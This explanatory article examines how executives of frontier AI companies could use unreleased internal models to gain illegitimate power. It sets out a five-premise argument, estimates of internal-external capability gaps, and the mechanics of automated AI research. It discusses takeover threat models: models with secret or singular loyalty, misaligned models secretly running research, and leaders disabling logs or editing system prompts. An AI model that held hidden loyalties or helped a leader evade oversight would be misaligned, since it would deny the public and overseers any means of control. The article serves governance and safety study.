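# How leaders of AI companies could gain power from models they keep internal

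## What internal deployment is and why it may give leaders power

Internal deployment means making an AI model available for use only within the company that developed it. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Most people know these models as products such as chatbots, coding assistants and services that other software uses. The companies often use the models themselves for months before customers can, and some models never go on sale. Since 2025, several research groups have argued that internal deployment could give a company's leaders a route to economic and political control. These leaders are the executives, founders and controlling owners who decide what the company's models, computing power and staff work on.

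*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gave the definition of internal deployment that much of the later work shares. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the model must already be doing useful work, which separates internal deployment from development. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does privileged work inside a developer, even if customers can use the same model, because a rule limited to exclusive models would miss many that matter for safety. That broader definition is sensible for a disclosure rule, but the narrower one, limited to models only the developer can use, better fits a question about leaders' power because an advantage depends on what other people lack.

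Insiders and customers may get different versions of the same underlying model. Developers train their public models to refuse some requests and put filters around those models. A helpful-only model is a version trained to follow instructions with few or no refusals, and usually only staff can use it. Kwon and Casper explain that these models are attractive because their users are employees rather than strangers, and because an unrestricted model is more useful for research. A company can also give an internal model permissions that no customer's chatbot has, such as reading private code or starting to train another model.

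Staff use internal models mainly to build more AI. Charnock and colleagues list AI research, engineering, generating training data, testing other models, safety research and maintaining the company's own computing systems. Stix and colleagues describe a range of delegation, from help with a query, through handing over part of a project, to a "virtual worker" that could replace whole teams. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that staff were "heavily" using an unreleased model, Model 2, for coding, data generation and multi-step tasks. The company had no plans to release it, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By then Anthropic's Claude models were writing a "large majority" of the code that went into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Executives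 also use AI for their own work. Stix and colleagues quote Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, on a new routine: "I think with AI and work with my colleagues."

### The argument in five premises

Suppose a company finishes a model that plans, programs and persuades better than any of its rivals' models. The chief executive postpones the release on security grounds and keeps a helpful-only copy, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests, for herself and four aides. Copies of the model design a stronger successor. She also asks the model which legislators could block a bill she wants, what would persuade each of them, and which of her own directors is likely to object. Her access is authorized, and the model does exactly what she asks. The company may log her requests, but the people who review the logs work for her.

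The example is invented. The argument behind it has five premises:

1. A developer holds a better model than anyone else can use.
2. That model speeds up AI research, and so extends the developer's lead.
3. Few people direct the model.
4. Those people can turn its capabilities into money, influence or force.
5. Existing checks do not see this happening, or do not stop it.

If all five premises hold, a few people could carry out an AI-enabled power grab, in which a person or small group illegitimately takes political control with the decisive help of AI. The following sections test the premises in order.

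The word "illegitimate" limits that definition. A company that grows very rich by selling a good product, or by using one well, has gained power legitimately, and much of what an ambitious executive might do with a strong model is lawful. Showing that leaders could gain power illegitimately also requires explaining how wealth or influence would become control that voters, courts and legislatures have not granted and cannot take back.

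The argument also requires all five premises to be true, and they are not independent. If they were, and each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, all five would hold only about 17 per cent of the time. But a model that can do the research makes human researchers less necessary, leaving fewer people to direct it and fewer who might report what they see. Evidence for rapid automation of research therefore supports several premises at once. If research speeds up only a little, rivals catch up and the company still needs a large staff, which weakens more than one premise.

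### Where the argument came from

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, briefly made an early version of the case in January 2025. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised the habit of testing a model shortly before release and treating it as harmless until then. That habit comes from ordinary products such as cars and toys, where crash tests and choking tests work because the danger falls on customers, who use the product only after it goes on sale. METR argued that a powerful model can harm people who never bought it, because thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody intended. On misuse by employees, METR added that society probably does not want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems.

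METR focused on what the public could know and did not trace how such misuse might lead to political control. It gave the example of a helpful-only image generator that can produce a photorealistic picture of any scene. Whoever has such a generator can fool people who don't know it exists and so don't know to distrust pictures. METR therefore recommended that companies test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, monitor that use, publish the rules for it, and protect whistleblowers.

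In April 2025, Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety organisation Apollo Research, published a primer that developed the worry about insiders into a scenario. The primer argues that a company whose models can do the work of AI researchers, its scarcest employees, may gain more by using its best model than by selling it, and that holding the model back also keeps it from competitors. It then describes how internal deployment differs in the model and its safeguards, who has access, and how they use it. Access might extend to the whole company, to selected teams, to the leadership only, or, in the most restrictive case, to the chief executive alone.

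The primer then describes two dangers. The first is loss of control, in which a company hands its research to a model that secretly works towards its own goals. The second is what the primer calls undetected and unconstrained power accumulation, in which the threat comes from people. It could go undetected because outsiders have learned to watch for new data centres and large hardware purchases, and progress through better software needs neither. It could go unconstrained because regulators move more slowly than an automated company, and because a strike has little effect on an employer with hardly any workers.

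Stix and colleagues illustrate the second danger with an executive who, along with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next model. The group may intend to misuse it from the start, or may begin with harmless uses and gradually come to misuse it. Ordinary corporate wrongdoing needs intermediaries and leaves a paper trail, but here the model does the intermediaries' work, writing persuasive material, finding psychological weaknesses and planning complex schemes. Stix and colleagues also consider a scenario in which no one plots to gain power, but a government comes to depend on a company's AI for critical operations and power gradually shifts to whoever controls it.

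The remaining chapters concern governance. The authors read more than twenty enacted and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union for language that might already cover internal use, and they compare AI with industries where the state regulates dangerous products before sale, such as pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides. They close with five recommendations to companies:

- checks for scheming models before internal use
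- rules on who may use a model and for what
- dedicated oversight bodies
- disclosure to selected staff and government agencies
- joint emergency plans with governments

The paper describes its account of internal safeguards as speculative and reports finding no public evidence about what permissions companies gave their internal models. The executive scenario is also least developed at its most important step, where clever plans and persuasive text would have to get soldiers or officials to obey.

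In the same month, the research organisation Forethought started from that point in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), asking whose cooperation a person needs to seize a state. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse, and AI that can replace those people removes the need to win them over. Forethought names three risk factors. A model with singular loyalty openly obeys one leader or small group over the law, company rules and other people. A model with secret loyalty appears to serve its users but has a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. With exclusive access, a few people can use capabilities that nobody else has. The report also argues that advanced AI would have capabilities useful for a coup, describes routes to a coup through military AI or more familiar means, and sets out safeguards for developers and governments.

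For models that never leave the company, exclusive access is the factor that matters first. Forethought argues that it is dangerous even before armies and ministries run on AI, which is when the two kinds of loyalty do most damage. Exclusive access also makes those loyalties more of a risk, because a chief executive who alone controls the best research model could use it to build secret loyalties that nobody else has the skill to detect. Forethought thinks the danger is greatest when one project is far ahead but remains when several companies are level. Its argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and in April 2025 it considered those capabilities far beyond the models of the day.

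In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of powerful AI. In a section on seizing power, he listed the actors he feared "in order of severity": the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He conceded that naming AI companies was "somewhat awkward" for someone in his position. These companies control large data centres, train the frontier models and know best how to use them. Some are also in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to indoctrinate through their products.

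Amodei also gave the best reason for placing companies below states. Companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so most of what an AI autocracy requires would be illegal for a company to build, "or at least exceedingly suspicious". This is a real obstacle to the fourth premise, but it depends on the fifth, because someone has to see what a company is doing to become suspicious. Elsewhere in the section, Amodei describes a "runaway advantage", in which each generation of AI helps to build the next and the leader becomes hard to catch. He raises it as a reason to keep authoritarian countries from getting there first, but the mechanism would work just as well for a company.

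Amodei wrote that ordinary corporate governance exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, and is "unlikely to be up to the task". He suggested that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to manipulate public opinion through their products, and not to let single individuals use large amounts of computing power in unaccountable ways. The last promise would rule out something close to what the executive does in Apollo's scenario. Amodei's statements show that the head of a leading developer considers the danger real and the usual corporate checks too weak for it, and he had little commercial reason to say so. They are not evidence that such an executive exists or could succeed.

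Researchers have since begun to measure parts of the problem. For example, *PowerBench* (2026) tests how much language models help users who seek to shift power, and whether that help depends on who is asking.

### Why safeguards against outsiders and misaligned models can miss a leader

Most protections against misuse depend on the company standing between the user and the model. Refusals, content filters, metered access and logging restrain customers, and computer security keeps out thieves. Companies also guard against rogue employees, whose lack of permission lets security staff catch them. A chief executive, however, can approve her own access, ask for the helpful-only version, and have someone change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every request.

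Such a change can take as little as one line in a system prompt. Stix and colleagues recount that in early 2025, the system prompt of Grok 3, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for a time told the model to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer appeared to confirm this. The account does not establish who wanted the line there, and Musk may have had no part in it. The press found out about the line in Grok 3, which was a public product, but an internal model has no public users who might notice one.

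Researchers who study misaligned AI look for models that depart from what their developers intended. A model that faithfully carries out a company leader's plan may show no such departure. Forethought therefore argues that the risk remains whether or not researchers learn to align AI, since a developer who can align a model to the good of society can also align it to one person.

A broad definition of misalignment can narrow this gap somewhat. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic counted a model's processing as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this definition in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). By that standard, a model that helped the company's chief executive break the law would be misaligned even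 if it was following instructions. But Mowshowitz lists the main dangers the report assesses as misaligned models acting on their own, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons, with no separate heading for misuse by the company's leaders.

Some safeguards help against all three dangers. A log that records what a misbehaving model did will also record what an executive asked it to do, and a rule that two people must approve a training run applies to whoever proposes the run. How well these safeguards work against a leader depends on whether she can switch them off and who else sees the results. Kwon and Casper point out that users, researchers, journalists and competitors notice what a released product does and talk about it. Outsiders rely on what the company chooses to tell them about an internal model.

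## The gap between internal and released models

The argument's first premise is that a developer has a better model than anyone else can use. "Anyone else" includes both the public and the company's rivals, and the evidence about each is different. The internal-external gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and the best model that outsiders can use. A company can have a wide gap without having a better model than its rivals have internally.

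### Why companies use models before releasing them

According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, companies use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it, while they run safety tests, evaluate the model and revise it. Some of the delay comes from work that only customers need. Engineers build classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for signs of dangerous use, such as help with a biological weapon. They also build the interface and arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, while lawyers and press officers prepare for the launch.

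A shortage of computing power also contributes to the gap. Chips are scarce, and a chip that is running a model for customers cannot train a new one at the same time. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (August 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel described companies shifting from running finished models for users to training new ones as AI gets closer to building its own successors.

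Companies also have reasons to be secretive. Once a model is on sale, competitors can study it, train their own models on its answers, and use it for their own research.

Testing, safeguards and product work delay a model's release. The resulting gap closes when the model goes on sale, unless staff already have a newer one. Secrecy and chip shortages could keep a model internal indefinitely. A developer can still get a lot of use from a model without selling it, as Anthropic has with its unreleased Model 2.

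### Why the gap may grow

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2 December 2026) argues that the leading companies will, by default, stop releasing models close to their best. He wants a rule requiring them to release each model before using it to build the next. His reasoning starts from recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI models to build more capable successors, and then use those to build the next ones. As this speeds up, he argues, the leading company loses more and gains less by releasing a model.

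Releasing a model also slows down a company's research by diverting effort to other work. Anthropic does not need Claude to make animated videos or design PowerPoint slides to do AI research, but customers want those things, so someone has to train the model to do them. The classifiers, interfaces and legal work take effort too. Patel thinks this slowdown is good for humanity but bad for a company trying to beat its competitors.

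He also expects releases to become unpopular. He thinks AI will start to automate some white-collar jobs from end to end in a year or two, though he says this has not yet shown up in labour-market data. Each new release would then threaten another group of workers, and companies might fear a backlash from voters or governments. They would face less anger if they continued the same research in private.

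The benefit of releasing models shrinks because a company could earn far more in the long run by being first to build superintelligence than by selling a little more access to today's models. In a passage reproduced in AdamYedidia (2026), *Dwarkesh on public model release*, Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness to show how far the companies' priorities have already moved. According to the letter's estimates, Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all Claude usage, up from under 10 per cent before July, and over 70 per cent of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. Patel concludes that these are really "RSI companies that happen to be serving users on the way", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.

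Those figures are an investor's estimates, and they measure where Claude is used, not how much better the internal version is. Anthropic's staff could account for a third of all usage while working with the same model as customers. The figures do support the claim that customers make up a shrinking share of the company's chip use, which would make it easier for the company to give them less.

A company far ahead of its rivals can hold back its best model and still sell the best product on the market, but a company level with a competitor loses customers as soon as the competitor releases something better. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for a company with a comfortable lead, and in late 2026 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had such a lead in released models.

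Companies also have financial reasons to release their models. Customers help pay for the chips that train the next model, and Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, now has shareholders who will look at its sales. But a company could keep its best model internal and sell what the model produces, such as scientific results or specialised products for businesses. It would then earn money from the model while its own staff remained the only people who could direct it freely.

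Long delays between training and release go back at least to GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and released seven months later, in March 2023. AI progress is faster now, so a seven-month delay would cover more of it, and will cover much more still if Patel is right about recursive self-improvement. The capability gap between internal and released models can therefore grow even if the delays don't get longer.

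### From months to capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough way to convert one into the other. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. It set the scale's arbitrary units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

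If internal models follow the same trend, the gap is the yearly rate multiplied by the delay in years. A company that keeps each new model to itself for six months would be 14 × 0.5 = 7 points ahead of what the public can use. If progress were three times as fast, the same delay would put the company 42 × 0.5 = 21 points ahead.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called the jump notable. At the ordinary pace of progress, a six-month delay would hide a slightly bigger gap than this jump. If progress were three times as fast, the same delay would hide a gap about four times the size of the jump.

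Progress in 2026 may have been faster than 14 points a year. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released in December 2025, a score of about 152. Fable 5.2 came eleven months later and scored roughly 22 points higher, a rate of about 24 points a year. This rate depends on which two models are compared, and it may overstate the pace because Fable 5.2 was above the trend. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score is a single data point. The table shows how large a gap different delays would produce at each rate.

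| Delay before release | At 14 points a year | At 24 points a year | At 42 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Three months | 3.5 | 6 | 10.5 |
| Six months | 7 | 12 | 21 |

The bottom-right figure is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-5.2 Pro and Fable 5.2. If the pace of progress tripled and companies kept models internal for six months, the public would be about as far behind as someone who, in November 2026, had only the best model from December 2025.

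These numbers estimate the capability gap that a delay would produce. They are not measurements of any internal model, because Epoch needs benchmark results to score a model and developers don't have to publish any for models they keep internal. The calculation also assumes that capability rises smoothly, but it rises in jumps. If a company has just finished a much better model, even a week's delay may mean a large gap between its internal and released models.

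Small differences on the index mean little, even between public models. The 90 per cent confidence interval for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, ran from about 133 to 138, a range as wide as the difference between the two 2026 records. A model's score can also change. Lee reported 166 points for Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, three fewer than it had by November. Epoch now also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72 per cent probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and 99 per cent that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

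A single score averages over very different abilities, which is a more serious problem for the argument about power. Lee found that when Astra led the index with 166 points, it scored 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Breaking into a computer system or speeding up AI research requires particular abilities, and an internal model might be far ahead of released models in one of them while its overall score is only a few points higher.

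A high score also doesn't mean that a model can do a whole job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A company with a seven-point gap may therefore have a noticeably better assistant and still need nearly all its staff. But the index doesn't measure some advantages that insiders have even when the public can buy the same underlying model. Insiders may be able to use it without refusals and run far more copies than any customer could afford.

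### What is known about the gaps in 2026

The most direct report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), appeared in Axios on 24 November and drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some questioned whether to train new ones at all.

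In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and pointed to a recent model whose training the company had delayed to improve security. In the replies Mills reports, neither company disputed that it has stronger models than it sells.

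The article's sources are anonymous. It gives no benchmark scores to support "far more powerful" and does not say how long staff had been using the unreleased models. But more than two dozen people is a lot for a story of this kind, and the employees who worry about safety would rather not have found what they describe. Their account also suggests a cause for the gap that Patel treats as secondary. If a company decides that a model is too dangerous to sell but keeps using it, its leaders gain exclusive access, even though the decision was made for safety.

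Mathematics provides evidence of the gap that anyone can inspect. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. In November a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with an unreleased "research" version of Claude. The hypothesis had been open for more than 150 years.

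These results show that both companies had internal models capable of extraordinary work, but not how much better those models were than the ones on sale. Measuring that would require giving a public model the same problems, prompts and computing time. The results also cover only a field in which the companies wanted to show off, because proofs are easy to check and make good publicity. A company that found its internal model unusually good at persuading legislators would have less reason to publish that finding.

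The time between a model's first internal use and its release is rarely known, and most of the available figures are minimums. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview, which the company later gave only to selected organisations, for at least six weeks before the public announcement. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress amounts to less than two points on the Epoch index. The real difference was probably larger, because Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models with strong hacking abilities, and most people still could not use it after the announcement.

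OpenAI has described a second case, an internal general-purpose model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. About two months after announcing the result, the company wrote that it had found failures in the model's behavior on long tasks, added monitoring and other safeguards, and then restored limited access. So the model existed for at least two months while the company worked out how far to trust it. Even insiders had less access than before during part of that time, so a company does not always get full use of a model it keeps internal.

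The known delays before release range from six weeks to a few months, similar to or shorter than the seven months for GPT-4. They don't clearly show that delays were growing by late 2026. But a company could by then do more with a model during those months, and some models, such as Model 2, had no release date.

### Why a gap is not a lead over rivals

Suppose two companies each sell a model that scores 174 and use one internally that scores 185. Both have an internal-external gap of 11 points, and neither leads the other. Each company's executives can use a better model than any customer can, but they have no advantage over the other company's executives. Suppose instead that one company is a year ahead of its rival and releases everything it builds. It has a large lead but no gap, so its executives have no better model than its paying customers do.

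The argument about power grabs depends on both some gap between internal and released models and some lead over rival companies. The gap lets a few people act on a public that lacks the same tools for hacking, persuasion or planning. The lead means that no rival's staff have an equally good model with which to notice or counter what those people do, and it gives the company a chance to pull further ahead. Forethought makes a fair point that the danger remains when several companies are level, since voters and officials are outside all of them. But a plot is riskier when a rival could expose it and would gain from doing so.

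Among released models, the top companies were almost level in late 2026. Ten days after Fable 5.2 set its record, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched it on the Epoch index and was three points behind it on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Fable's five-point record therefore gave Anthropic no lasting lead over OpenAI. Release dates are also a poor guide to who is ahead internally, since OpenAI must have had a model of about that standard in training or testing when Anthropic set the record.

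There is much less evidence about internal models at different companies. *My picture of the present in AI* gives one researcher's view that Anthropic's best internal models speed up engineering more than OpenAI's do, and that Google DeepMind gets substantially less of a speed-up than OpenAI. This is a personal estimate rather than a test result, and a speed-up depends on how staff use a model as well as how good it is. The companies may not know who is ahead, because each sees only what the others publish or let slip.

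Open-weight models set a different limit on exclusive access. Anyone can download their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run them on suitable hardware without asking the developer. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured their lag by counting the days from when a proprietary model on sale first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Older models had similar lags, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

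Other estimates are close to these. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on METR's measurements of the longest tasks a model can complete half the time. With that lag, when the best closed model can manage tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, the best open one can manage tasks that take about seven hours. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

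The lag is longer in at least one field that matters for seizing power. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking. An average across all benchmarks would make defenders who rely on open models look better equipped than they are.

All of these comparisons start from the day a closed model went on sale, but Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before its release. If they had the same head start with the model that Kimi later matched, Kimi's lag behind them would have been 106 days, instead of the 64 measured from release. With the same assumption, Ergo's lag would have been 217 days. Anyone could then have downloaded a model of the same capability between three and a half and seven months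 after insiders first had it.

By the time others match an internal model, the insiders would usually have a better one, so others can keep catching up without ever closing the gap. An executive whose plan depends on one particular ability, such as finding software flaws that no defender can find, has a few months before others have it too. If the plan requires staying ahead for years, the company has to improve its models faster than its rivals can, and releasing them late does not help it do that.

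## How automated research could widen a developer's lead

The argument's second premise is that a strong internal model can extend a company's lead, because it can do much of the research needed to build the next one. Forethought expects that once AI surpasses human experts at AI research, the leading project could improve its algorithms much faster than before and gain a huge advantage over its rivals.

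### One round of the loop

Suppose a company's researchers want their next model to learn more from the same amount of training. They give the problem to several thousand copies of their best internal model. The copies read the results of past experiments, write code for new training methods and test each method on a small model. Most of the methods fail, but the researchers use the few that work in the next big training run. The resulting model is better at predicting which methods will work, so its copies waste fewer experiments in the next round.

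In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides this loop into three stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour, which raises the company's total research effort, which in turn produces an even more capable model.

The loop can weaken at any stage. If staff have to check everything the copies do, a better model adds little labour. If the copies must wait for chips to run experiments, extra labour adds little to the total effort. And if researchers have already found the easy improvements, a lot of extra effort may produce only a slightly better model.

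### How fast a lead can grow

Suppose the leading company progresses s times as fast as a follower. In t months the follower makes t months of progress and the leader makes s × t, so the lead grows by (s − 1) × t months. A company that starts three months ahead and moves three times as fast will be 3 + (3 − 1) × 6 = 15 months ahead after six months.

The lead is measured in months of progress at the follower's pace, so a follower that never sped up would need 15 months to reach the leader's current level. If that pace matches the recent trend of 14 points a year on the Epoch index, the lead would have grown from 3.5 points to 17.5.

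The table shows the lead of a company that starts three months ahead, at three speeds of progress. The two lower speeds come from estimates of Anthropic's recent progress, discussed below.

| Leader's speed relative to the follower | Lead after six months | Lead after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 5.4 months | 7.8 months |
| 1.9 times | 8.4 months | 13.8 months |
| 3 times | 15 months | 27 months |

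The formula assumes that the leader keeps the same speed advantage throughout, and that the follower neither speeds up nor copies anything. A real follower will probably do at least one of these. It will eventually build a model as good as the one that sped up the leader, and can then use it to speed up its own research.

Suppose automated research triples a developer's speed, and the follower is three months behind when the leader automates. If the follower keeps to its old pace, it reaches the same point three months later. By then the leader has made progress that would once have taken nine months, so the gap has grown from three months' worth of progress to nine. The follower's speed then triples too, and the gap stops growing. The follower is still only three months behind in calendar time, because it can now make nine months' worth of progress in three.

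If rivals automate their research in the same way three months after the leader does, the leader's advantage in capability grows, but rivals still match each of its abilities three months after it gets them.

### When progress speeds itself up

The formula treats s as fixed, but recursive self-improvement could make s rise, or s could fall after an early burst. Which happens depends on what researchers call r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency is the capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power.

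If a company's models do all of its research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling its software efficiency lets it run twice as many artificial researchers. But each doubling of cumulative research effort takes twice as much work as the one before. The pace therefore depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles with each doubling of cumulative effort. If r is 1, the workforce also doubles, so each doubling of effort takes as long as the last. If r is 2, the workforce quadruples, so if the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take six and three. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows by only about 41 per cent, and the doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months.

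In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. At 1.2, each doubling would take about 87 per cent as long as the last, so progress would accelerate gently. At 0.4, each doubling would take about 50 per cent longer than the last, and at 3.6, about a sixth as long.

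The range is wide partly because the data are poor. To estimate r, researchers need to know how fast software efficiency has improved. Epoch AI finds that relaxing some statistical assumptions behind estimates of that rate can change them by nearly a factor of ten. It also suspects that most of the improvement came from better training data, and that much of the measured gain came from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. If so, past rates may be a poor guide to what thousands of automated researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

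The main dispute is about computing power for experiments. A company can add artificial researchers quickly, but these researchers still have to train models to test their ideas. Suppose doubling research labour raises total research effort by only 41 per cent, or half a doubling, because the company has no more chips for experiments. Then r would have to be above 2 for progress to speed up.

Some economists take the stronger view that progress can go no faster than the slowest-growing input allows. Davidson thinks the evidence from 2026 rules this out, because progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed while computing power didn't start growing correspondingly faster. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of chips for experiments will slow progress later. Some algorithms may also show their advantage only in very large training runs, so automated researchers couldn't discover them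 through small experiments.

Davidson concludes that self-sustaining acceleration "could go either way", but a lead can grow without it. He expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating. At those speeds, a leader would gain six to 12 months of progress in half a year on a rival that hadn't automated its research.

### Why more code need not mean equally faster progress

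Companies already use AI for a large share of their research work. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collected the companies' own figures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a paper for Apollo Research. They use "handoff" to mean gradually delegating all AI research to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They worry mainly that a misaligned model could end up running the research, but their figures are also relevant to how fast a company can move.

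| Company | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Agents doing research and engineering at any one time, August 2026 | About 30,000 |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development work that Claude "leads", February 2026 | Under 1 per cent |
| Anthropic | The same share, August 2026 | 26 per cent |
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote, November 2026 | Over 90 per cent |
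| OpenAI | Workdays of agent effort per workday of human labour in its research organisation, November 2026 | 5.7 |

Claude's share of the code was already above 80 per cent six months earlier, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, so the increase in the work that Claude leads is more informative than the increase in code. Anthropic distinguishes between carrying out a specified task, working out how to reach a given goal, and deciding which problems to work on. A model can write nearly all of a company's code while people still make most of the decisions.

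Suppose a research project takes 16 hours, half of it coding, and a model makes the coding eight times as fast. The coding now takes one hour instead of eight, so the researcher finishes the whole project in nine hours, about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law.

Researchers may do somewhat better than this by changing how they work. When code is quick to write, they can build five versions of an experiment rather than think hard about which one to build. The Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic model that allows for this substitution, gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, which is still far below eight. This figure measures only the researcher's output, which has to pass through the remaining stages of Davidson's loop before it leads to a better model.

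By the same arithmetic, companies have a strong reason to automate the remaining work. Making half of the work instant doubles the speed, but making 90 per cent of it instant raises the speed tenfold. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude's sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person to respond. Without the waiting, they would finish about five times as fast.

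Companies have already cut back human review, one of the slow stages of research. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people look at about 50 of them. People still set the direction of research and approve the most consequential steps, such as expensive training runs. Pistillo and colleagues report that the companies expect to automate the whole research process between 2027 and 2028. Full automation would also remove staff who might object to what their leaders were doing.

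How much AI speeds up people's work is hard to measure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), models from early 2025 slowed down experienced programmers in a randomised trial. Newer models sped programmers up in a follow-up study, but METR no longer trusts the method. Some programmers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to work without it. Others now run several agents at once, so the time spent on each task is a less useful measure than it was.

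Asking staff for their own estimates of the speedup is easier but not much better. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research objected that a staff survey at Anthropic mostly captured impressions, and called the evidence that Mythos had sped up research extremely limited. Redwood made this criticism before METR's staff went into the company to look for better evidence.

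### What models can do on research tasks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's latest tests of public models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the people.

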